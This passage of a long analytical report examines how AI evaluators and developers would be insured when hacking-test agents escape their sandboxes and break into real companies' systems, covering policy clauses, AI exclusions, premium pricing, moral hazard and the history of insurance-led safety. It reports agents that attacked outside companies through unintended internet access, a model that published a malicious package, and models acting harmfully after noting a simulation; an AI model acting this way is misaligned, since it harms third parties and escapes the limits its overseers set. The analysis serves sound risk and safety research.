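Corvus excludes liability that the insured takes over from someone else by contract, except for an unintentional breach of an indemnity agreement relating to technology services. The exception is oddly worded, because an evaluator that pays what it promised hasn't breached anything. It would have to argue that the exception also covers an indemnity that the evaluator honors.

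Embroker covers liability that the policyholder assumes in an "indemnity contract", but its definition of that term refers to media errors and network security events, not botched technology services. The evaluator would have to show that the break-in was also a network security event, which raises the same difficulty as cyber cover. Before signing an indemnity, an evaluator should send the clause to its insurer and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers it.

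Fines are even less likely to be insurable. Embroker pays them only where the law allows, and it excludes claims over unfair competition and deceptive practices, with an exception for privacy breaches. Corvus covers government enforcement actions only through its optional cover for regulatory proceedings, which requires a privacy or security breach. California's Insurance Code forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition law, and insurers have no duty to defend those claims. In California's suit against OpenAI, the company would therefore have to pay any such penalties itself.

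### The developer's policies

If the retailer sues the developer instead, the developer can seek payment first from the evaluator's insurer, provided their contract required the evaluator to add the developer to its policy as an additional insured. Under Embroker's terms, the policy then covers sums the developer owes because of the evaluator's acts or omissions.

Corvus offers less cover to an additional insured, which here would be the developer. It covers the developer only if the claimant sues both companies, and not for liability that arises solely from the developer's own acts. The developer would therefore lose this cover if a retailer sued it alone, or if its prompt were found to be the only cause of the break-in. Anything the insurer paid for the developer would come out of the evaluator's limit, leaving less for the evaluator.

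The developer can also try to claim on its own technology policy. Philadelphia Consolidated's definition of a claim includes mistakes by vendors for whom the policyholder is legally responsible. That fits a developer that is legally responsible for its evaluator's open connection, but the developer must still meet the policy's other terms.

The developer's insurance may not matter much for a $900,000 claim, because large companies often agree to pay the first several million dollars of a loss themselves (the "retention"). They buy insurance for much bigger losses, usually in layers from many insurers, each of which pays only after the layers below are used up. Chubb's Bermuda office, for example, advertises up to $15 million of technology and cyber cover that starts only above the first $75 million. At $15 million per insurer, a developer would need 20 insurers to get $300 million of cover.

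The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside its own money for losses (self-insurance) and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by its parent, but neither would bring in outside money. For comparison, Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

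Damage from the known escaped tests probably comes to far less than these sums. A more capable agent that spread through many companies' systems could cause damage exceeding them, and the developer's own assets would then matter more to the victims than its insurance.

British government departments generally don't buy commercial insurance, because the state can absorb its own losses more cheaply. Taxpayers would therefore pay for a successful claim over one of AISI's tests. US federal agencies mostly don't buy it either.

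### The retailer's own insurer

The retailer may get money fastest from its own cyber policy, which pays for investigating a break-in and restoring data without anyone having to prove fault. Its insurer can then seek to recover what it paid from the evaluator and the developer.

The retailer may still have to argue that an AI program counts as an attacker under its policy. A policy like Corvus' covers use of the insured's computers by an "unauthorized person", and the intruder was a program that no human had told to go there. Analysts and experts in Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) asked whether autonomous AI fits the usual definitions of an attacker. A court would probably side with the retailer, because a business that buys cyber insurance expects it to cover break-ins, and courts favour the policyholder when wording is unclear. Some insurers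 have removed the doubt. In 2024, for example, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement that extends its cover to security failures caused by AI.

If a test by AISI, which is part of the British government, damaged someone's systems, the victim's insurer could try to refuse the claim under a war exclusion. Corvus' exclusion applies to computer operations that degrade or manipulate information in another country, if the US government attributes them to a foreign state. An insurer is unlikely to have much success calling a botched safety test an act of war, but the exclusion's wording doesn't require a hostile purpose.

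### One faulty environment, several claims

When an evaluator uses one environment for several customers, as Irregular did, a single fault can produce claims from several victims. The insurer then has to decide whether to treat them as one claim or several.

Many policies contain a related-claims clause, which treats claims with a common cause as a single claim made on the date of the first. The link between them can be loose. PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institutions Information Security Protection Policy* (2016) describes wording under which acts are related if they share any "fact, circumstance, situation, event, transaction or cause".

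Suppose an evaluator has a policy with a $5 million limit per calendar year and a $100,000 retention per claim. One faulty environment lets three developers' models break into four companies' systems. Each company wins $2 million, and each case costs $250,000 to defend, so the total cost is $9 million. Two of the companies file claims in late 2026. The evaluator discovers the other two break-ins in February 2027, and those companies file claims that spring.

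If the claims are separate, each year's policy covers two of them. Two claims cost $4.5 million, of which the insurer pays $4.3 million after two retentions. If the claims are related, all four fall under the 2026 policy and share one limit.

| How the insurer treats the claims | 2026 policy pays | 2027 policy pays | Evaluator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate claims | $4.3 million | $4.3 million | $0.4 million |
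| One related claim | $5 million | Nothing | $4 million |

The clause costs the evaluator $3.6 million here, and could easily bankrupt a small firm. The victims would suffer too, because insurers often pay claims in the order they settle. The companies that claimed in 2026 might be paid in full while the other two competed for what was left.

The evaluator could win the argument about related claims and still not reach the 2027 limit. The insurer could rely on the exclusion for prior knowledge, arguing that the evaluator's leaders knew in 2026 that the environment was faulty, even if they hadn't yet found every victim.

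The clause helps the evaluator when the claims are small. If the retention is $100,000 and ten companies each have a separate claim that costs $100,000 in all, the evaluator pays the whole $1 million because no claim exceeds the retention. If the ten count as one claim, the evaluator pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $900,000.

Irregular's statement that the later disclosures concerned one issue and were "not materially separate incidents" could matter in such a dispute. An evaluator has obvious reasons to reassure its customers this way, but if it faced several large claims, its insurer would cite the statement to argue that they arose from one incident. If the claims were many and small, the evaluator would want to make that argument itself.

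A court wouldn't have to accept the description. In *Bay Cities Paving v. Lawyers' Mutual* (1993), the California Supreme Court treated a lawyer's two mistakes as one claim, reasoning that acts can be related logically as well as causally. But both mistakes had harmed the same client in the same way, whereas Irregular's environments led to break-ins at unconnected companies. The attacks on the company with the shared name would probably count as related. The other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July arose from different scenarios, so their victims have a better argument for separate limits. Under the loosest policy wording, though, unintended internet access might be enough for all the incidents to count as related.

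The date of the first mistake can matter more than the number of claims. Technology policies often have a retroactive date and don't cover mistakes made before it. Beazley's *A&E Professional Liability/MediaTech* policy also excludes later acts if they are related to an act from before that date. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, about three months before the earliest of the others. An evaluator whose policy had similar wording and a retroactive date of March 1 could lose cover for the later break-ins too if the insurer showed they were related to the January one.

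### The new AI exclusions

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it unless another exclusion applied. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are starting to address AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it. One reason is that litigation is growing. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

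The most widely discussed exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms many American insurers use. Its three optional exclusions for general liability policies became available in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to a separate type of policy for products and completed work.

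The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. That definition clearly covers an agent that writes commands. The exclusion doesn't distinguish between testing and deployment, so it would apply to an unreleased model in an evaluator's environment as well as to a public chatbot.

The new exclusion changes little for most escaped tests, because general liability policies already excluded most damage to data. It would matter if an agent caused physical damage, for example by getting into a factory's control system and overheating a furnace. The evaluator's general liability insurer might have had to pay for the furnace before, but wouldn't under a policy with the exclusion. A technology policy might not cover the furnace either, because Corvus's policy excludes damage to tangible property and Embroker's covers it only in limited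 circumstances.

Exclusions in technology policies would do evaluators far more harm. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. According to Insurance Journal, it removes coverage for claims over the use or development of AI. Nearly all of an evaluator's work is using AI or helping others develop it, so a policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless to an evaluator. The evaluator might not notice the exclusion until it filed a claim, especially if the insurer added it at renewal.

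It isn't clear how common such clauses are. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected them to spread quickly but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. No major court decision had yet interpreted the exclusions.

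### Insurance written for AI

Several insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, but most of it is meant for systems already in use. Since 2018, the large German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI vendors' guarantees about how well their products will perform. If a product makes more errors than guaranteed, the insurance helps pay what the vendor owes. The furniture retailer has no such guarantee, and an agent that breaks into its system has, if anything, exceeded the performance a vendor would guarantee.

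Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a liability policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims from customers and other third parties harmed by an underperforming AI tool. Those third parties could include people with no connection to the policyholder, but the insurer judges underperformance against how the tool worked at the start. A new model in a hacking test may have no earlier performance to compare with.

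The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. This suits a company that sells a finished agent and wants to reassure buyers. But a model in a hacking test may no longer have the safeguards that certification would examine.

In 2024, AXA XL, part of the French insurer AXA, introduced a cyber insurance endorsement for businesses that build their own generative AI models. It addresses poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of AI regulations. Those risks don't include a break-in at an unrelated company during a test.

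An evaluator would therefore probably do better to change its technology policy than to buy one of these products. It could ask the insurer to name AI evaluation as a covered service and to confirm that an agent's attack on the wrong target doesn't count as a deliberate act by the evaluator. It should also ask for a coverage limit that legal fees don't reduce. Before agreeing, the insurer would want to know how often the evaluator's agents had reached real systems and what each break-in had cost.

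## How would an insurer price a test that could reach real systems?

An insurer would estimate how many break-ins an evaluator's tests are likely to cause in a year, multiply that by the average cost of a break-in, and add a margin. At the break-in rates Irregular and Anthropic have published, and with some assumed costs, an evaluator with 20,000 runs a year would pay between $221,000 and $520,000. Neither figure is very reliable, because the rates are based on a handful of break-ins from one firm's test environments. Pricing also affects safety, since an evaluator has little reason to pay for better containment if it doesn't lower the premium.

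### The basic formula

Insurers call the average yearly cost of claims the expected loss. They add a loading to cover their expenses, their profit and the risk that their estimates are too low.

Premium = (expected break-ins per year × average cost of a break-in) + loading

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a longer version for AI agents that also adjusts the price for the system's safeguards, the industry that uses it and the risk of many losses at once. Trout works for AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they are insurable.

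Suppose an evaluator performs 20,000 hacking runs a year, each break-in costs its insurer $200,000 including legal fees, and the insurer adds a loading of 30% of the expected loss. All three numbers are invented. At Irregular's estimated rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the evaluator would have fewer than two break-ins a year. At the rate in Anthropic's July count, six in 141,006 runs, it would average about 0.85 a year.

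| | At Irregular's upper limit | At Anthropic's July rate |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per year | 2 | 0.85 |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $170,000 |
| Loading (assumed 30%) | $120,000 | $51,000 |
| Premium | $520,000 | $221,000 |
| Premium per run | $26 | $11 |

If the evaluator sold these runs as four tests at an assumed $400,000 each, the premium would be about a third of its revenue at the higher rate and a seventh at the lower one. The evaluator would probably try to pass this cost on to developers. Insurers often use revenue to estimate how much risky activity a company carries out, but Trout and colleagues would rather measure the company's use of AI directly. That should be easy here, because an evaluator can count its runs.

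### What is a safeguard worth?

Assume again, for illustration, that an independent check of the internet connection would prevent 80% of the break-ins and cost $150,000 a year. At the higher rate, the check would reduce the expected loss from $400,000 to $80,000. If the insurer recalculated the premium, it would fall from $520,000 to $104,000. The evaluator would save $416,000 in premium, more than the $320,000 reduction in expected loss, because the loading shrinks too. Even at Anthropic's rate, the evaluator would save about $177,000, so the check would still be worth buying.

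Suppose the insurer charges $520,000 whether or not the evaluator does the check. If the policy covers every loss in full, the evaluator saves nothing by doing it. If the evaluator has to pay the first $50,000 of each loss itself, preventing 1.6 break-ins a year saves it $80,000, which is less than the check costs. An evaluator that looked only at its own finances would skip a precaution that prevents damage worth more than twice what the precaution costs. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

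Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied how insurance affects a customer's care when the insurer can observe that care and when it can't. He drew this distinction in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) and applied it to liability insurance in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the insurer can observe care and price it, a customer with enough assets buys full cover and takes every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. If the insurer can't observe care, the customer buys only partial cover, which leaves it some reason to be careful, but it will generally still take too little care.

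Shavell expected insurers to find equipment easier to observe than behaviour. They can cheaply verify that a customer has installed a safety device, but not how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. By the same reasoning, an insurer could check an evaluator's firewall more easily than how closely an engineer watches the logs in the thirtieth hour of a run.

The discount also has to be large enough to make the check worth buying. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. On a $520,000 premium, a 25% discount would save $130,000 and a 40% discount would save $208,000. A fully insured evaluator would therefore buy the $150,000 check to get the 40% discount but not the 25% one, although a check this effective ought to earn 80% off.

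Cyber insurers haven't always looked closely at their customers' precautions. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes a RAND study that found that many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, while others adjusted the price for specific security practices. Those insurers usually learned about the practices from questionnaires, which applicants can answer wrongly or dishonestly. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have also failed to use the claims process to hold customers to their answers, perhaps because they fear losing business or losing in court.

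An insurer could instead wait for an evaluator to make a claim before raising its premium, but this would work slowly because break-ins are rare. At Anthropic's rate, and if break-ins are independent, an evaluator without the check would have a 43% chance of going a year without a break-in. With the check, the chance would be 84%. A year without a break-in is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluator is careful.

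### How good are the published rates?

The two rates in the example describe different kinds of run. Irregular gave only an upper limit for its "advanced simulations" with several developers' models, while Anthropic counted only Claude's runs. The type of run can matter a lot. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, which would mean about 1,600 in 20,000, but that test was deliberately open, so an insurer shouldn't apply its rate to a sealed one.

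An insurer also has to decide which incidents and which transcripts to count. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company, which would probably make one claim for all of them. Counting three victims instead of six runs halves the lower premium to about $111,000. Dividing the seven runs that Anthropic eventually found by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search would give a premium of about $76 a year. That is far too low, because the search included huge numbers of transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking tests.

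Even with the right denominator, the three July incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they had been independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate. The corresponding premiums range from about $23,000 to $323,000.

The incidents were not independent, though, because they all involved unintended internet access in one firm's environments, a fault that Irregular says it has fixed. The insurer therefore needs to check whether an evaluator's environments can reach the internet, because the average rate may be much too high if they can't and much too low if they can.

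The models are changing too. When Anthropic simulated the test in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate might justify a lower premium. But Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. If this continued, the models an evaluator tested at the end of a one-year policy could complete tasks eight times as long as the models tested at the start could, and might do more damage if they escaped.

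Figures for AI as a whole suggest the same. Trout and colleagues estimate that reported incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents became more costly. They caution that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm.

Finally, an insurer pays only when a break-in leads to a claim. Evaluators miss some break-ins, especially since those in Irregular's tests usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Victims may not notice either, and those that do may not have a good legal claim. Pricing on claims alone would make the insurance cheaper, but it would also make an evaluator that never warned its victims look safer to insure than one that did.

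### When the damage exceeds the evaluator's assets

An average of $200,000 per break-in doesn't account for rare disasters. Suppose one break-in in 2,000 causes $200 million in damage, for instance by shutting down a large company for weeks. At two break-ins a year, the evaluator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such a disaster each year, which adds $200,000 to the expected annual loss.

The insurer would probably want to add more than the usual 30%, because it has to keep money available for a loss that large. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate charge for this in its premium formula, based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If each case is a year, the disaster would happen in one of every 50 of those worst years, so the average loss in them would be $4 million. An insurer that charged 5% of that amount (an assumed rate)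 would add another $200,000 to the premium.

Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200 million disaster, and the evaluator has $20 million in assets. The expected harm is $200,000, but the evaluator can't pay more than it has, so its own expected payment is only $20,000. A $50,000 control that halved the chance of a disaster would prevent $100,000 of expected harm but save the evaluator only $10,000. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it weakens the incentive to be careful even when the evaluator has no insurance.

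Having few assets also weakens an evaluator's incentive to buy insurance. Full cover for the disaster would cost at least $200,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would go toward damage beyond what the evaluator could pay. Shavell (1986) showed that a company whose assets are below a certain level will rationally buy no liability insurance, even if it dislikes risk.

Negligence law reduces the problem, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the control cost only $15,000. Under strict liability, the evaluator wouldn't buy it, because halving the risk would save $10,000. Under negligence, the evaluator would buy it if courts considered it proper care, because doing so would remove the whole $20,000. In Shavell's basic model of negligence, nobody buys liability insurance, because a careful company never has to pay. He notes that companies may buy it when they aren't sure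 what a court will consider careful. Evaluators can't be sure, since no court has yet set a standard for them.

A government could require evaluators to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take. If the evaluator with $20 million had to buy $100 million of cover, the premium before loading would be $100,000. A control that halved the risk would save the evaluator $50,000 in premiums, provided the insurer noticed the control and adjusted the price.

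If insurers can't observe how careful a company is, compulsory insurance generally makes companies less careful, and Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may work better. That requirement would keep out companies with few assets, even if their work was worth more than the damage it risked. In AI evaluation, it would exclude many nonprofits.

### One fault, several policyholders

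Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 50 evaluators, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of five or more in one year is only about 0.3%, so the insurer could safely operate with a few million dollars in reserve. But if all 50 use test software with the same hidden flaw, there might be a 2% chance that they all suffer the loss in the same year. The expected total would still be $1 million, but the insurer would need $50 million to cover the losses in such a year.

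Signing up more customers doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared failure has probability *q* and raises each customer's average loss by *D*, the variance of the average loss per customer is at least *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², however many customers the insurer has. The insurer has to limit its exposure in other ways, such as by lowering coverage limits or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

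The 2026 incidents show that losses can spread through a shared evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the break-ins as a problem in "the evaluation supply chain", because three developers' incidents involved the same vendor, Irregular. An insurer that covered Irregular and all three developers could face claims under four policies because of one badly chosen company name.

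A shared model can also link different evaluators' losses. Mythos 5, for example, acted against outsiders in both Irregular's and AISI's tests. When several evaluators test the same new model in the same week, an insurer that covers them is partly covering a single risk, even if they have never worked together.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude some shared risks for now, such as losses from failures of the AI companies whose models a customer relies on. That exclusion may be reasonable for a bank with a customer service agent, but it would be a poor one for an evaluator, because nearly every claim against an evaluator would involve something another company's model did.

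### Pricing without past claims

Insurers normally base prices on years of claims, but Xu and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such history yet. According to the book summary service getAbstract, AIG also had little data when it launched an internet security policy in 1997. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for companies that had a security certificate. Insurers traditionally begin with limited cover and extend it as claims come in. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because the models will have changed by the time insurers have enough claims.

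An insurer can estimate the cost of a break-in from ordinary cyber claims, because a retailer rebuilding its ordering system has much the same bills whether the intruder was a person or a model. Trout and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of break-ins by testing the insured system itself. The evaluator's insurer could do this by splitting the frequency into parts and measuring each separately.

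Suppose 1 run in 250 has an open path to the internet, which is 80 of the 20,000 runs. If 1 in 20 of those agents attacks an outsider, there are four attacks. If live monitoring stops half of them before they do any damage, two break-ins remain. These rates are invented, but an insurer could estimate each one by inspecting a sample of environments, running the model in a simulated version of the internet, and staging fake attacks to see whether anyone responds. The insurer could then work out a fair discount for a safeguard. For instance, a check that found four in five of the open paths would reduce the expected number of break-ins from 2 to 0.4.

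The agents' behaviour would be the hardest part of the risk to measure. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting from these results what the models would do on the real internet.

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method that estimates the likely loss from the agent's logs, the customer's assets and the task. On simulated data, it reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. A flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. If evaluators faced a flat price like this, the careful ones might drop their insurance or buy less of it, leaving the insurer with the riskiest customers, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

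The method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because otherwise the insurer has no comparable cases to learn from. A hacking agent that may use any technique to find its flag has an unusually open-ended role, and the isolation of the test environment is often the only firm restriction on what it can do. An insurer might therefore price sealed tests but refuse to cover tests on the open internet, or cover them only up to a low limit.

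## Has insurance made other risky industries safer?

Insurers have probably made some industries safer, most clearly where their own engineers inspected machinery and the owner had to fix the faults to stay insured. In cyber insurance, the closest case to AI evaluation, insurers asked little of their customers for about twenty years and became stricter only after ransomware had caused them large losses. Good evidence is scarce in every industry because better technology and new laws usually arrived around the same time as insurers' rules.

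### Can an insurer do a regulator's job?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case that insurers can reduce accidents. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it saves money on every accident its customer avoids. An insurer that knows a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. Unlike a government agency, an insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk.

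A shorter version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps police recover a stolen car. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. This deterrence doesn't benefit the driver who buys the device, but it does benefit an insurer that covers thousands of cars, and insurers often took 20% off the premium of drivers who fitted one. American car insurers also pay for an institute that crash-tests new models. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers are not always better than agencies or courts.

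Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do only limits the harm that insurance causes. Suppose a trade has 10 accidents a year when nobody is insured. Once everyone has insurance, people take less care and the number rises to 15. The insurers then impose safety rules, and it falls to 12. The rules have prevented three accidents, but the trade still has two more than it had without insurance.

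Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. If one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a cheaper policy.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that the result depends on how careful people were without insurance. If the trade in the example had 20 accidents a year before insurance, perhaps because its companies were too poor to pay for the damage they caused, 12 is an improvement. Trout works at AIUC, which didn't fund the research.

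Studies of car insurance give each side some support. Trout cites one from 2004 that found strong evidence that drivers took less care once insured. In a more recent study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But these volunteers were already safer than average, so monitoring might not have the same effect on other drivers.

### Boilers and electrical equipment

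In the 1850s, almost one steam boiler exploded every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Many people saw the explosions as acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. Some members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that regular inspections could prevent most explosions. Hartford Steam Boiler began business in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

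Hartford sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers examined boilers, told owners what to repair and returned regularly. Owners had a reason to let them in because inspection came with the insurance, and Hartford had to pay for damage from faults its engineers missed, which gave it a reason to make them look carefully. Boiler policies still commonly allow the insurer to suspend cover at once if an inspector finds a dangerous fault.

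*Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper from the period, reproduces a count of the defects that inspectors found in 1915. The count includes 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale, which can make the metal overheat. The paper reports that inspection lowered the loss ratio (the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims) and warns that spending less on inspections could raise it sharply.

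The count doesn't show how many of these defects would have led to an explosion, and owners who bought the insurance may have been more careful to begin with. The law was changing too. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. The case for inspection is still convincing, because an engineer can see a cracked plate before it fails, and repairing the plate costs far less than an explosion.

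Insurers needed a different method for electrical fires, since they couldn't inspect every lamp and switch in a city. In 1894, Chicago insurers began to fund a testing laboratory, run by the engineer William Merrill, that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers sent in their products, and the laboratory tested them against published standards. Products that passed could carry its label, and its inspectors visited the factories to check that later products matched the one it had tested. Insurers and city inspectors looked for the label, so unlabelled products were harder to sell.

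*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) counts electrical standards among the insurers' successes. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how many fires the laboratory prevented. Total fires would be a poor measure because the number of buildings with electricity was growing quickly. A fair test would compare similar products with and without the label. The laboratory did make it less common for rivals to benefit from one insurer's research without paying for it, because many insurers shared the cost and manufacturers later paid for their own tests.

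### Twenty years of easy questions

People expected cyber insurance to work in much the same way. In 2001, Schneier predicted that companies would choose their software partly to get an insurance discount. Woods and Moore (2019), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, compared such predictions with the evidence. They interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed several earlier studies.

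Customers' security had little effect on the price of their insurance. In one of the earlier studies, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues analysed 235 documents that insurers had filed with American regulators. They found that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored the customer's security, and that application forms included only basic questions about technology. The underwriters in London told Woods and Moore that they gave discounts for good security overall but couldn't say what any single control was worth. One said that keeping good logs wouldn't earn a customer even a 10% discount.

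Most controls cost far more than such a discount saves. Woods and Moore compare the discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which reward people who are already studying but don't lead anyone to enrol.

Large customers often didn't complete the application form. Their brokers instead arranged a call with several underwriters, and some questions went unanswered. Brokers also sent customers to the insurers with the easiest applications, so an insurer that asked hard questions risked losing business. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium, so it has little reason to negotiate a cheaper policy with stricter security conditions.

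Few policies contained such conditions anyway. One exception was the policy that Columbia Casualty sold to Cottage Health, a California hospital group. The insurer refused to pay for a data breach, saying that Cottage had left factory settings unchanged and used systems for which security updates no longer existed, despite having said otherwise in its application. A court dismissed the insurer's suit in 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try to settle out of court first. Many in the industry thought that Cottage should have negotiated the security condition out of its policy.

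Insurers were more useful after a break-in, when they supplied lawyers and investigators. In 2018, the law professor Shauhin Talesh described them as "compliance managers" who helped businesses deal with data breaches. His study drew on industry conferences, online seminars and marketing documents, so its evidence was mostly insurers' descriptions of themselves. Talesh left open how much the services were worth. In 2021, he and Bryan Cunningham examined insurers' growing use of data and technology and concluded, in a passage Trout quotes, that its effect on insurers' behaviour was "largely symbolic".

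Nine interviews in one market are a small sample, and an underwriter's private judgement may not show up in a regulatory filing. But the interviews, the filings and the application forms all support the same conclusion. The more serious limitation is that Woods and Moore published just before ransomware changed the market.

### What ransomware changed

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, reports that attacks rose by 300% in 2020. American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017 and roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

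After the ransomware losses, insurers could turn customers away. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that applicants and brokers had previously sought out the insurers with the lowest prices and standards, so better-informed insurers could not use what they knew. The losses ended this and made room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push customers to improve their security.

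Trout reports that insurers came to agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and endpoint detection (monitoring individual computers for signs of an intruder). Insurers also began to scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier level. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers price cyber risk well overall, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that their customers became safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $67 million in claims. If it doubles its prices the next year and pays the same amount in claims, its loss ratio halves even though its customers suffered just as much damage.

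Insurance may also have encouraged the attacks, because criminals can demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay. AI evaluation shouldn't have this problem, since an escaped agent doesn't choose victims because they are insured.

Some of the stricter requirements may not last. The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed wanted cover to become scarcer so that they could ask tougher questions. Cover did become scarcer, but by 2025 the insurance broker Aon was again describing the market as friendly to buyers. Insurers will probably keep asking for multi-factor authentication, which is now cheap and common. They would find it harder to keep an expensive requirement if a rival was willing to drop it.

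### When the customer gives a false answer

An insurer's security requirement does little if the customer only claims to meet it. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. Its policy began in April 2022, and ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on the server the attackers reached.

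In *Travelers v. International Control Services*, filed that July, the insurer asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as if it had never existed. The company agreed in August, so the court never had to decide how wrong an answer must be before an insurer can rescind a policy.

Ben-Shahar and Logue see advantages in insurers accepting most answers and looking closely only when a customer makes a claim. Insurers avoid the expense of investigating every applicant, and the threat of losing cover gives all customers a reason to answer honestly. But an honest executive may not know how the company's servers are set up, and the threat won't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed.

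The method can also harm third parties. International Control Services lost cover for its own damage. But if an evaluator wrongly told its insurer that all its test networks were sealed, and the insurer rescinded the policy after a break-in, the furniture retailer might lose its best chance of collecting $900,000. An insurer that tested the networks before issuing the policy would protect the retailer much better.

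### Do the required controls prevent break-ins?

In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' security questionnaires with their records of cyber incidents. Companies that hardened their systems, for instance by applying standard secure settings to their servers, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident than companies that didn't. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have had one, even when they used it widely.

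These figures don't prove that hardening prevents break-ins, because customers described their own security and a company that hardens its servers probably does many other things well. Marsh McLennan also sells cyber insurance and advice. Still, the figures are awkward for insurers, because the control they are best known for requiring had a much weaker link with safety than some others. The link may be weak partly because companies overstate how widely they use the control, as International Control Services did.

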